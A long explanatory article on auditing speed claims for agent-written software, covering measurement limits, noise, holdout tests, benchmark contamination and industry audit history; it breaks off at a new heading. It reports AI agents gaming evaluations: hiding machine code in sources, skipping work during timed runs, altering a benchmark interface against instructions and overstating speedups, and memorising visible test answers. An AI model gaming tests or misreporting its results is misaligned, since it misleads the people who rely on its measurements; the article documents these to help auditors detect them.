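minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak calculation rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger value instead of the sum because a processor can calculate and move data at the same time. Suppose a program adds up a billion 64-bit numbers, which occupy 8 gigabytes, on a server whose memory delivers 200 gigabytes per second. Reading the numbers takes at least 8 ÷ 200 = 0.04 seconds. If the developer claims 0.01 seconds, the program cannot have read all the numbers from memory in that time, so the claim is false as stated.

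Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through the calculation for a GPU kernel that multiplies two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers. This takes about 137 billion operations, and NVIDIA's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes 0.029 milliseconds at the chip's 3.35 terabytes per second. No kernel that does this work can therefore finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Real kernels take longer because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip, so the group advises looking closely even at a result that exactly matches the limit.

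The same check works on ordinary computers. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu applied it to a popular table of performance figures that programmers memorise for rough estimates. The table gives 8 GiB per second for reading a solid-state disk in sequence. According to Google's documentation, all eight disks of the cloud machine behind that figure can together deliver at most 5,000 MiB per second, or about 4.9 GiB per second. The figure is too high because the benchmark reads the same 1 GiB file repeatedly, so after the first pass the data comes from memory instead of the disks. Luu found the error using the code and a specification page, although he had never worked on a problem where disk speed mattered.

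A result below the limit is false only if every correct program must do the work counted in the calculation. The byte count is usually more reliable than the calculation time, because a program normally has to read each input once. The calculation time depends on the algorithm and the number format, which allowed the agents in *Omokage* to beat an estimated limit legitimately. NVIDIA's tool for calculating limits uses the dimensions of the data but not its contents, so it cannot account for shortcuts that repeated values make possible. Lin and colleagues therefore review both the limit and the kernel when a kernel beats the limit.

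A result above the limit may still be false, as it was for the wrong softmax kernel with the believable speedup of 1.741.

### Building, tuning and checking outputs

Building from source ensures that the program under test is the one whose code a reviewer can read. This matters for agent-written software. Lin and colleagues found submissions that hid ready-made machine code in the source file as a long string of text and loaded it when the program ran, so reading the source would not have shown a reviewer what that code did.

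The baseline needs current versions, sensible settings and the same freedom to round numbers as the new program. If a public benchmark has rules for running it, both programs have to be run under them. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu's agent reported that its text-search engine was 1.4 times as fast as the leading Rust library on a public suite. Luu had told the agent to run the tests in the official way, but it had changed the interface between the suite and its engine, which allowed the engine to use extra optimisations. The engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library when the tests were run properly.

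Luu let the agent continue for a few hours, and it claimed that its engine was now 1.28 times faster. After another minute of looking, he found more problems, including a test in which the engine was supposed to count matches in a text but returned the count without reading the text. With these problems fixed, the engine was 1.4 times slower. Luu overturned both claims by rerunning the agent's own benchmark under the published rules, without new workloads or statistics.

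If a tester checks outputs only once, before timing starts, a program can skip the work during the timed runs without being caught. Lin and colleagues describe a kernel that did the full calculation during the correctness check and left the right answer in memory. On the timed runs it did nothing, and the right answer was still there. A tester can prevent this by erasing the output before each timed run and checking it afterwards.

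NVIDIA's timing procedure is a reasonable model for GPU code. It runs each kernel 10 times without recording the result, then times 50 runs, and repeats the whole sequence three times. Before every timed run, it empties the chip's cache and supplies a fresh copy of the inputs. It also fixes the clock speed, which otherwise varies with temperature and load. These precautions make the result repeatable but somewhat artificial, because in normal use the clock speed varies and the cache often holds useful data. Anyone estimating their own costs should therefore measure under normal conditions too.

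### Noise and bias

A program rarely takes the same time twice. Java programs vary more than most because the system that runs them compiles some of their code during the run and sometimes pauses to reclaim unused memory. Georges and colleagues measured 14 Java benchmarks and found that the standard deviation, the typical spread between runs, was around 2 percent of the average for most and higher for several.

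Many developers deal with this by running a program several times and reporting the best time, on the theory that the best run had the least interference. Georges and colleagues tested this practice on five garbage collectors, the components that reclaim unused memory. On one database benchmark, the best of 30 runs made a collector called SemiSpace look clearly faster than one called GenCopy, because SemiSpace had one very good run among many mediocre ones. The two collectors' average times were almost the same.

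The researchers repeated such comparisons across many benchmarks, memory sizes and three kinds of processor. Depending on how they summarised the runs, up to 16 percent of start-up speed comparisons produced a winner when the difference could have been chance. With some methods, more than 3 percent produced the wrong winner. Averages and medians were consistently more reliable than best times and, unlike best times, seemed to improve with more runs.

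More runs do not help if something in the setup favours one program every time. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) compiled the same programs at two levels of optimisation and varied details that should not have mattered, such as link order, the order in which a tool joins the compiled files into a finished program. They tried 33 orders for a version of the Perl interpreter. The higher optimisation level made the program 7 percent slower in some orders and 8 percent faster in others. Each order gave much the same result whenever the researchers repeated it, so the differences were not random fluctuations.

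Another detail was the size of the environment, a block of text settings that the operating system passes to every program. Adding unused text to it frequently changed the running time of a tiny test program by about 33 percent, and once by almost 300 percent. The settings sit in memory ahead of the program's working data, so a longer block moves the data, which the processor may then handle faster or slower.

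An agent that tries hundreds of edits and keeps whatever scores better is particularly exposed to this problem. Almost any edit moves code around in memory, and some of the apparent improvements may come only from where the code happened to land. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring in many randomly chosen setups and combining the results. The processors they tested are now very old, and the effect on a typical program was smaller than in the Perl case. The median gap between the best and worst link order was 2 percent on one processor and 8 percent on the other. This is enough to discredit a 2 percent gain measured on a single build, but not a 50 percent one.

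Rented cloud machines add further variation. Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner (2019), in *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud. How Bad is it Really?*, collected more than 4.5 million measurements of small Java and Go tests. The standard deviation ranged from 0.03 percent of the average to more than 100 percent, depending on the test and the type of machine. They could still reliably detect slowdowns of 10 percent or less when they ran both versions of the software on the same machine in random order.

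Running the tests in random order separates changes in the machine from changes in the program. If a tester runs the old version all morning and the new one all afternoon, and the machine slows down at lunchtime, the new version will look slower than it is. If the order is random, the slowdown affects both versions. In a talk on cloud testing, Leitner also recommends comparing a version with itself. Any difference must be measurement error, so a claimed gain of that size is not evidence of improvement. Finally, he advises testers to accept that some small differences can't be detected with the machines available.

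### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how much the timings vary and how small a gain the tester wants to detect. For a comparison of two averages, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²

where n is the number of runs of each version, s is the standard deviation and d is the gain, both as percentages of the running time. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which means that it will detect a real gain of size d four times out of five.

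If the timings vary by 5 percent and the claimed gain is 2 percent, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 98 runs of each version. A benchmark that takes ten minutes would need 196 runs in total, or about 33 hours. The tester could then report, for example, "2 percent faster, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 3.4 percent". Halving the claimed gain to 1 percent quadruples the number to 392 runs of each version.

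Testers need far fewer runs when run times vary less. With the 2 percent variation typical of the Java benchmarks, 16 runs of each version are enough to detect a 2 percent gain. Running the versions in pairs also helps, because a slow spell that affects both cancels out when the tester subtracts one time from the other. If three-quarters of the variation is common to both runs in a pair, about 25 pairs can replace 98 separate runs.

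The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repetitions within one running program are not. If a Java program happens to compile badly at the start, every later repetition runs slower. Georges and colleagues therefore restart the program many times, average all the repetitions from each start into a single measurement, and calculate the interval from those measurements.

None of this is necessary for a speedup as large as the 4.4x claimed for vinext, which will be clear after a few runs. The tester's time is better spent on other machines and workloads.

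### Replaying 740 speedups

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested how well a large set of speedups holds up on different machines. They used three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, which ask coding agents to make real open-source projects faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a change known to speed up the project, which is the standard for judging the agent. If the reference patch doesn't make the code faster, the task can't measure the agent's performance.

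The researchers ran all 740 reference patches in three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors but used different generations of Intel and AMD chips. A patch counted as valid only if it met the benchmark's entry rule in all 12 replays.

| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster than the old code in every replay | Valid in every replay | Median change in running time |
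|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

The 39 understates GSO's result. Its rule generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test, so a patch could fail by reaching 1.19 on one test in one replay. Most of the patches that failed still made the code faster every time. Requiring success in all 12 replays is also harsh, because a patch with a 95 percent chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54 percent of the time if the replays were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may exclude usable tasks.

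SWE-Perf's timings varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but it has a more serious problem than noise. Its median gain was only 0.03 percent, counting only the part of each gain that a statistical test supports, while the benchmark's own threshold is 5 percent. This is probably because SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, which developers wrote to check correctness and which may hardly use the optimised code. GSO and SWE-fficiency use tests designed to measure speed. A buyer can make the same mistake by timing a new database on a test application that rarely queries it.

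The audit also provides evidence that agents can produce real speedups. GSO and SWE-fficiency together have 450 tasks with valid reference patches. Agents produced correct patches that beat the original code on 449 of these tasks and matched or beat the reference on 384. These figures take the best patch for each task from ten publicly released sets, so no single agent did that well.

### The same timings under another scoring rule

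How the timings are summarized can change which agent wins, even when everyone agrees on the timings themselves. Eight agents, identical except for the AI model behind them, appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. Chen and colleagues found that the two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. The agent running on GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other. The leaderboards use different tasks, which explains some of the differences, but when the researchers rescored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, the number of pairs ranked differently fell to 6.

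GSO gives one point for a correct patch that is at least as fast as the reference, and nothing for anything less. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup to get a ratio r for each task, and then takes the harmonic mean of the N ratios:

score = N ÷ (the sum of 1/r over all tasks)

It treats any r below 0.001 as 0.001. An agent that matches the reference on every task scores 1. If it matches the reference on 497 tasks and gets 0.001 on the last, that one task adds 1,000 to the sum, and the score falls to 498 ÷ 1,497 = 0.33. This can happen even if the agent never makes any code slower, because a failed patch counts as no change. If the reference made the code 1,000 times faster, no change gives a ratio of 0.001.

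For each of the eight agents, the ten worst tasks out of 498 accounted for between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the sum that determines the score. The researchers tested raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 to limit the effect of any one bad task. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third.

A rule for averaging speedups that penalizes slowdowns harshly can be the right one. In the earlier example of twenty database tests, a rewrite doubles the speed of nineteen and is 20,171 times slower on the last. The geometric mean of the speedups is 1.18, but the harmonic mean is about 0.001, which is a much better warning for anyone who needs the twentieth operation. A team that runs many unrelated batch jobs might reasonably prefer a gentler rule. If the reproducer publishes the speedup for every test, readers can apply whichever weights suit their work.

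### Using AI as the checker

Most of this procedure is tedious, but a coding agent can already write the scripts and run a benchmark 196 times overnight. It is less clear whether an agent can also judge the claim, since Luu got poor results with AI checkers.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran a controlled experiment on a related task. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results and look for coding errors. Some worked without AI and some used ChatGPT as an assistant. The rest had to leave the work to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper or the code.

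| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1.70 |
| People assisted by AI | 32 of 35 (91%) | 0.74 |
| Led by AI | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0.23 |

The 37 percent figure is weak evidence about current systems. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window in 2024, while today's agents can install software and run code on their own for days. The task also differed from checking a speed claim, because timings vary between runs and a statistical result should not.

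The comparison between the first two groups is more useful. People with an AI assistant reproduced the results about as often as people without one, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Reproducing a published number is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong, and this applies to speed claims too.

More recent evidence from software is mixed. The bug-hunting agent in *Omokage* caught faults that the hidden tests had missed, but the AI inspectors in the Meta and Stanford study also flagged legitimate kernels. At NVIDIA, Lin and colleagues have a person review any kernel that might become an official baseline, even after an AI model has read it, because new tricks keep appearing.

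An agent's help is safest when a person can easily check its findings. If an agent reports that a program gives a wrong answer on a particular input, or runs ten times slower on a particular file, a person can confirm it by running that one case. If it reports that a claim holds, running one case is not enough. The person has to know which tests the agent ran and whether it changed them, as Luu's agent did despite his instructions. The timing code and the run rules should therefore be in files that the agent cannot edit, and the raw timings should go into a log that it cannot rewrite.

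## Tests the developer has not seen

Locking the timing code and the logs stops an agent from falsifying a measurement, but the agent can still fit its program to the tests. To find out how much of the speedup carries over to other tests, someone has to time the program on a holdout, a set of tests the agent has not seen. The hidden inputs in *KernelBench-Verified* were a small holdout.

### What happened to FRE

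Luu's text-search engine, called FRE, looks for regular expressions, which are patterns such as "a line that starts with a date". *The benchmarkpocalypse*, from August 2026, compares it with the leading Rust library at four stages, in this order:

| Stage | Tests | FRE compared with the Rust library |
|---|---|---|
| After a month of work by the agent | rebar, run the agent's way | 1.4 times faster |
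| First look at the holdout | ripgrep's tests | 10 times slower where it finished |
| After the agent learned that a holdout existed | ripgrep's tests | 2.4 times slower |
| After Luu checked the run rules | rebar, run by its own rules | 1.5 times slower |

The agent took about two weeks to match the Rust library on rebar, a public suite of regular-expression tests, and another two to beat it. Luu then ran the tests from ripgrep, a file-search program, and FRE's running time grew so fast on some of them that he gave up waiting. After he told the agent that he was judging it on a holdout, it cut FRE's running time to 2.4 times the Rust library's overall, and 4 times on the tests he thought mattered. He found out after writing this up that the agent had not followed rebar's rules, so FRE had not actually beaten the Rust library on rebar.

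The change from 1.4 times faster to 1.5 times slower therefore came from a faulty measurement and is not evidence of overfitting. The evidence is the gap between the two test suites when Luu ran both properly. FRE was 1.5 times slower on rebar and 2.4 times slower on the holdout, ripgrep's tests, so it did about 1.6 times worse on tests it had not been tuned on. That figure is rough because the agent kept changing the code between measurements. The two suites also test different kinds of searching, so FRE might have done worse on ripgrep's tests even if the agent had never seen rebar.

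Luu chose the holdout "somewhat arbitrarily". The first few suites he looked at were already part of rebar, he knew too little about regular expressions to write good tests himself, and he did not trust an agent to write them. Ripgrep's tests are also public, so the model behind the agent may have been trained on them.

Luu had told the agent from the start not to overfit, but telling it about the holdout worked better. He had seen this before, although he says he has not tried enough examples to know whether it generalises. The agent also had more time to work after this warning, and Luu had no second agent working without it for comparison. He wrote the post quickly and found a new fault nearly every time he spent a minute looking for one, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. After one more night of work, the agent reported that FRE was 1.5 times faster than the Rust library, and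 Luu stopped checking there.

### Why a long search finds gains that are not there

An agent can report a false speedup even if it never adapts its program to the tests. Suppose it writes 100 variants, all exactly as fast as the original, and times each one once. If the timings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percent, the best of the 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the true speed, so the agent will report a gain of about 7.5 percent. The expected false gain rises to 9.7 percent with 1,000 variants and 11.6 percent with 10,000.

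The problem remains even when the variants really do differ in speed. If their true speeds have a standard deviation of 1 percent and timing noise has a standard deviation of 3 percent, the variant with the best timing out of 100 will look about 7.9 percent faster than the average variant. Only a tenth of the measured variance comes from true speed, so the expected real gain is a tenth of the measured gain, or about 0.8 percent.

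Small false gains can also compound. Suppose the agent tries one change at a time and times each new version once against the current one. The difference between two such timings varies by about 4.2 percent, so half of the changes that have no effect will look like improvements, by 3.4 percent on average. An agent that keeps twenty of these changes and multiplies the gains will report a program 1.95 times as fast as the original, although its speed has not changed.

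Fresh timings fix this. After picking the winner, a developer can discard the timings used to pick it and measure it again against the original program, using the same tests. The luck in the first timings does not carry over to the new ones, so the false gain disappears.

Only different tests can expose overfitting. An overfitted program really is faster on the original tests, so timing it on them again will not reveal the problem.

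Buyers can make the same mistake. A company that times ten products and picks the fastest has probably picked one whose timings were partly luck, so it should time that product again before using the result to decide how many servers to order.

### How questions wear out a holdout

A holdout works because the developer finished the program without seeing it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that once a team sees its holdout score and changes its work in response, the work depends on the holdout, and later scores are no longer independent evidence. Hardt's main example is machine-learning competitions, in which teams see their scores on hidden data and try again. A company's internal performance benchmark, he adds, can become unreliable for the same reason.

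Using the same test data to choose a rule and to score it can greatly inflate the score, even when the analyst seems careful. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in one half of the records, and kept only those that showed the same pattern in the other half, the holdout. A rule built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63 percent on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50 percent because the labels were random.

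An agent optimising for speed could do the same. It could propose hundreds of small changes, test each one on the holdout, keep those that appeared to help, and report the total speedup on the same holdout.

The team's remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely. For a performance test, the training data would be the public tests, and each question would be a new version of the program. Thresholdout works as follows:

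1. It compares the version's average score on the public tests with its average on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, it returns the public score. The developer learns only that the holdout agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

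The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer cannot find the exact holdout score by making tiny changes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved that the answers stay within a chosen error of the truth with high probability. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. Honest developers therefore use up the holdout slowly, while a developer who keeps overfitting soon gets no more answers.

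Competitions need less than this, because a leaderboard shows only each team's best result. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed releasing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise showing the old score again. In the version they recommend for real use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder, their leaderboard method, with a simple attack. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the attacker's score rose quickly, though the final entry did no better than guessing on another 8,000 answers. The Ladder's scores stayed close to the entries' true accuracy.

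| Method | What the developer learns | What stays hidden | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard | The score of every submission | The test data | None against repeated use: the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions |
| Reusable holdout | Agreement with the public score, or a noisy holdout score | The exact holdout score | Accurate answers until the budget runs out |
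| Ladder | A new score after a clear improvement | The scores of all other submissions | An accurate best score, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions |

The difference matters most for agents, which can submit far more often than people. As submissions rise from 10 to 1,000, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's grows by a factor of about 1.4.

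Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a real competition and found little overfitting under the ordinary rules. Their Ladder algorithm produced almost the same ranking. But the teams averaged about nine submissions each, which a coding agent can make in an hour.

The Ladder's simplest form also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A software vendor with several subsidiaries, or an agent that can register its own accounts, could therefore make a holdout unreliable even if it looked well protected.

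These theorems fit performance tests only loosely. They assume that each test is an independent random draw from the workload and that scores lie between 0 and 1. A speedup has no upper limit, though an auditor could instead score the share of tests on which the new program is at least 1.2 times faster. By the standard bound that Blum and Hardt start from, a single evaluation on 200 tests estimates that share only to within about 10 percentage points, and getting within 1 point takes more than 18,000 tests, which few benchmarks have. Auditors can still follow the practical advice to answer few questions and reveal little in each answer.

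### Scoring agents on work they cannot see

Four researchers at Weco AI measured how often an agent's gains fail to carry over to tests it has not seen. They presented *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and reprinted it in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Their agents improved a program over 100 steps while seeing only a public score, and the researchers then computed a private score on more realistic work.

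For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speedup of one kernel, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used the kernel. For 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a suite of scheduling, packing and similar puzzles, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full hidden set. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private score did not.

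By that definition, 73.8 percent of the KernelBench results and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. On KernelBench, longer searches widened the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The definition of a hack is very broad. A genuinely faster kernel may speed up the whole network so little that timing noise hides the gain, and the private test would then count it as a hack. The test also counted a kernel as a hack if the full network failed to run. Some agents had switched off the calculation of gradients, which training requires but the public test did not measure. Whether that is cheating depends on whether the task implied that the kernel had to work in training.

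For the purposes of measurement, the US standards agency NIST treats an agent's intentions as irrelevant. It considers whether a solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if no written rule forbids it. On that view, the 73.8 percent figure is useful, but it measures how often public gains failed to become real ones, and only some of those failures involved a trick.

The researchers tried one safeguard, called retrospection. At certain points, the agent reviewed the history of its own work and judged whether it was exploiting the test. Any warning went into its later instructions.

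| When the agent reviewed its work | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with a 10% chance | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15 percent of steps should help when reviewing 10 or 20 percent does not. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on one benchmark and the highest on the other. A buyer should not accept an agent's review of its own work as a substitute for a holdout.

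The study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which are now old. There is some evidence of improvement since then. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) used the same comparison of public and private scores on a subset of KernelBench, and found that reward hacking declined along a line of agents that had repeatedly rewritten their own software. Nobody had selected the agents for reduced reward hacking, and the experiment could not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

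*SpecBench* deals with correctness rather than speed, but it shows how a search can discard the better program. An agent had to write a C compiler. At one point in the search it had a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because only the visible score counted.

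### A public test wears out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure how well AI models fix bugs. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model must write each fix without seeing the tests used to check it. But the projects, fixes and tests are all public, and AI companies train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the tests during training.

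OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was contamination. All three models OpenAI examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

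The second was that many of the tests were wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 problems for OpenAI that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Some tests required a particular function name the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features the description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On at least one of these, its reasoning included the name of a required setting, recalled from the project's release notes.

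OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice as well in July. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

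OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it had an interest in the result. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), a software researcher complained that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, which would have let others check the findings. Even so, the quoted fixes are strong evidence of contamination, and OpenAI reported contamination in its own models too.

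Contamination undermines a performance claim when the model remembers the test inputs and writes a program that suits only them. If the model instead remembers a good optimisation from its training and uses it, the program really is faster, and the buyer has no reason to object. A public speed test may therefore stay useful for longer than a public test of a model's ability, but it still needs fresh inputs.

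### A standard holdout audit

No agreed procedure exists for auditing the speed of agent-written software on hidden tests. The evidence so far supports one along the following lines.

**Who writes the tests.** Whoever writes the hidden tests should know the field and have no stake in either the new program or its baseline. Independence alone is not enough, because an outsider may not recognise a bad test, as Luu's difficulty in finding a holdout shows. The developer of each program can suggest kinds of test but should not see the final ones. Hidden tests must not add requirements. Zhao and colleagues handled this well in *SpecBench*, where visible tests check one feature at a time and hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the public tests might time lookups and writes separately, and the hidden tests might run both at once, if the published specification says that users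 will do so.

The best source of hidden tests is a record of real use. An auditor could log a month of queries from several organisations, remove personal data, and sample at random within each type of query. Types that take up more of the total running time should get more weight, and rare but very slow queries should be sampled separately, because a random sample may miss them. The auditor then splits the sample at random into a public half and a hidden half.

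The random split can distinguish overfitting from a change of workload, which Luu's experiment could not. Both halves come from the same workload, so a program that has not overfitted should do about equally well on each. If a program is 1.8 times faster on the public half and 1.1 times faster on the hidden half, most of its gain on the public half is overfitting.

The sample of tests has to be fairly large because speedups vary from test to test, often by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. With that much variation, the 95 percent interval for the geometric mean is roughly 20 percent either way with 25 tests, 10 percent with 100, and 7 percent with 200.

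The simplest safe rule is to allow one scored submission for each claim. Before the scored run, the auditor can check that the program starts and gives correct answers on the public half. If a vendor wants to submit new versions later, the auditor can use the Ladder's rule and release a new score only after a clear improvement. All companies under common ownership should count as one participant. The auditor should also record failed and withdrawn submissions, since otherwise a vendor could withdraw bad results and keep trying until it got a good one.

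The program must run on the auditor's machines without a network connection, or it could send the hidden tests back to its developer. Agents have also found answers that evaluators left accessible. NIST describes some that looked up benchmark answers online and others that found a future bug fix in a project's version history. Cloud services are harder to audit because the vendor runs the program and can record every query. An auditor should assume that the vendor has seen any test run on its service, and should use each test only once.

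Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants each score to come with the results of a manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and, where part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a separate score for that part. A speed audit should also report the speedup on both halves with intervals, the number of submissions, the exact versions and settings, and the results for each type of test. Before the first submission, the auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden tests, a short code that reveals nothing about them but would change if anyone altered them. Outsiders can later use it to confirm that the auditor did not swap tests to help a favourite.

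The auditor should retire a hidden test as soon as it leaks, and the whole set on a date or after a number of submissions announced in advance. Waiting for signs that developers have fitted their software to the tests is risky, because the resulting higher scores look like progress. The auditor can move retired tests to the public half, where everyone can inspect them, and draw new ones from more recent logs.

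### Can anyone trust a secret test?

Vendors have good reason to distrust hidden tests. A test may be faulty, as OpenAI's audits found many to be, and a vendor who cannot see it cannot point out the mistake. The auditor can reduce this risk by running several existing programs on every test before the audit begins. If no established program passes a test, the test is probably wrong. For each *SpecBench* task, Zhao and colleagues wrote a reference program that passes every test, which at least proves that the requirements do not contradict each other. A vendor who disputes a result should be able to see the test, provided the auditor then retires it.

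Another complaint is that the hidden workload may not resemble anyone's real work. The published half largely addresses this, because a vendor can inspect it and object before the audit starts. The complaint is also weak when a buyer runs the audit on its own logs for its own purchase, because the tests then need to represent only that buyer's work.

Favouritism is harder to rule out, even with an honest auditor, because people adapt to the software they have. Users of a database that is slow at one kind of query learn to avoid it, so their logs contain few such queries, and a rival that handles them well gets little credit. FRE may have faced a similar disadvantage, since ripgrep is built on the Rust library that FRE was trying to beat, and Andrew Gallant, the library's main author, maintains both ripgrep and rebar. This could account for part of the 2.4-fold gap, but not for the searches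 that never finished. An auditor can draw logs from users of several products and report each group separately, so that readers can see whether the new program wins only on its own customers' logs. The logs will still lack queries that nobody runs because every existing product is too slow at them. A vendor whose main advantage is on those queries will have to supply its own tests and disclose that it did.

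## Vendor benchmark disputes and the audit rules they produced

Vendors of databases and processors have disputed each other's benchmark results since the 1980s. They have argued about who should check results, when an optimisation counts as cheating, what a company may say in an advertisement, and whether customers may publish their own measurements. Two industry bodies, one for databases and one for processors, wrote rules in response, usually after a vendor had found a way around the earlier ones. Some of those rules suit agent-written software, but others were written for products that stay the same for months.

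### Cash machines and the founding of the TPC

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to record each withdrawal or sale in a central database as it happened, and vendors competed to show that their systems could handle the most transactions per second. Many quoted TP1, a benchmark that began inside IBM and imitated the work of cash machines. According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), TP1 scores were too high because the benchmark left out the network and the time people spend at the machine. Shanley adds that TP1 was loosely defined and that nobody supervised the tests.

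The database researcher Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test, DebitCredit, in April 1985. It covered the network and the users, and required a system to complete 95 percent of transactions in under a second. The number of users and the size of the tables had to grow with the claimed speed, so a vendor could not get a high score on a tiny database. Vendors also had to publish the full price of the system, including five years of maintenance. DebitCredit was a good benchmark, but nobody enforced it, and vendors dropped requirements that lowered their scores and advertised the results anyway.

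In August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The council released its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989, basing it on DebitCredit. TPC-A had stronger tests of whether the database completes each transaction fully and keeps it after a crash, which stopped vendors from gaining speed by leaving out safeguards. Vendors also had to publish a full disclosure report, with enough detail for others to check and repeat the run.

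Rivals read these reports and complained about them, but the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints. During 1990 and 1991, it assigned that work to its Technical Advisory Board. Anyone can challenge a result. The board investigates and makes a recommendation, and then the full council votes. If the council finds a major violation, it removes the result from the official list. The council consists of member companies, many of which compete with the company under investigation. These competitors have the knowledge and motive to find faults, but they also have a reason to vote against a rival.

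Removing bad results did not stop companies from exaggerating good ones. In June 1991, the TPC adopted fair-use rules that required companies to quote results accurately, completely and carefully in advertising. It has enforced the rules with retraction orders and fines. Shanley, who wrote the history for the TPC, thought the rules had largely stopped companies from claiming results they did not have, but conceded that many users and journalists still thought the TPC was too lenient.

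Even a supervised benchmark exaggerates progress over time. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second and the highest was 3,692, about 111 times as many. Shanley did not believe real systems had improved that much. Hardware and software did get better, and vendors fixed performance bugs the benchmark had exposed. But the first systems were barely tuned, and vendors learned how to run the test from each other's reports. The cost per transaction per second, which the TPC also required vendors to publish, improved only fivefold.

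### Oracle's discrete transactions

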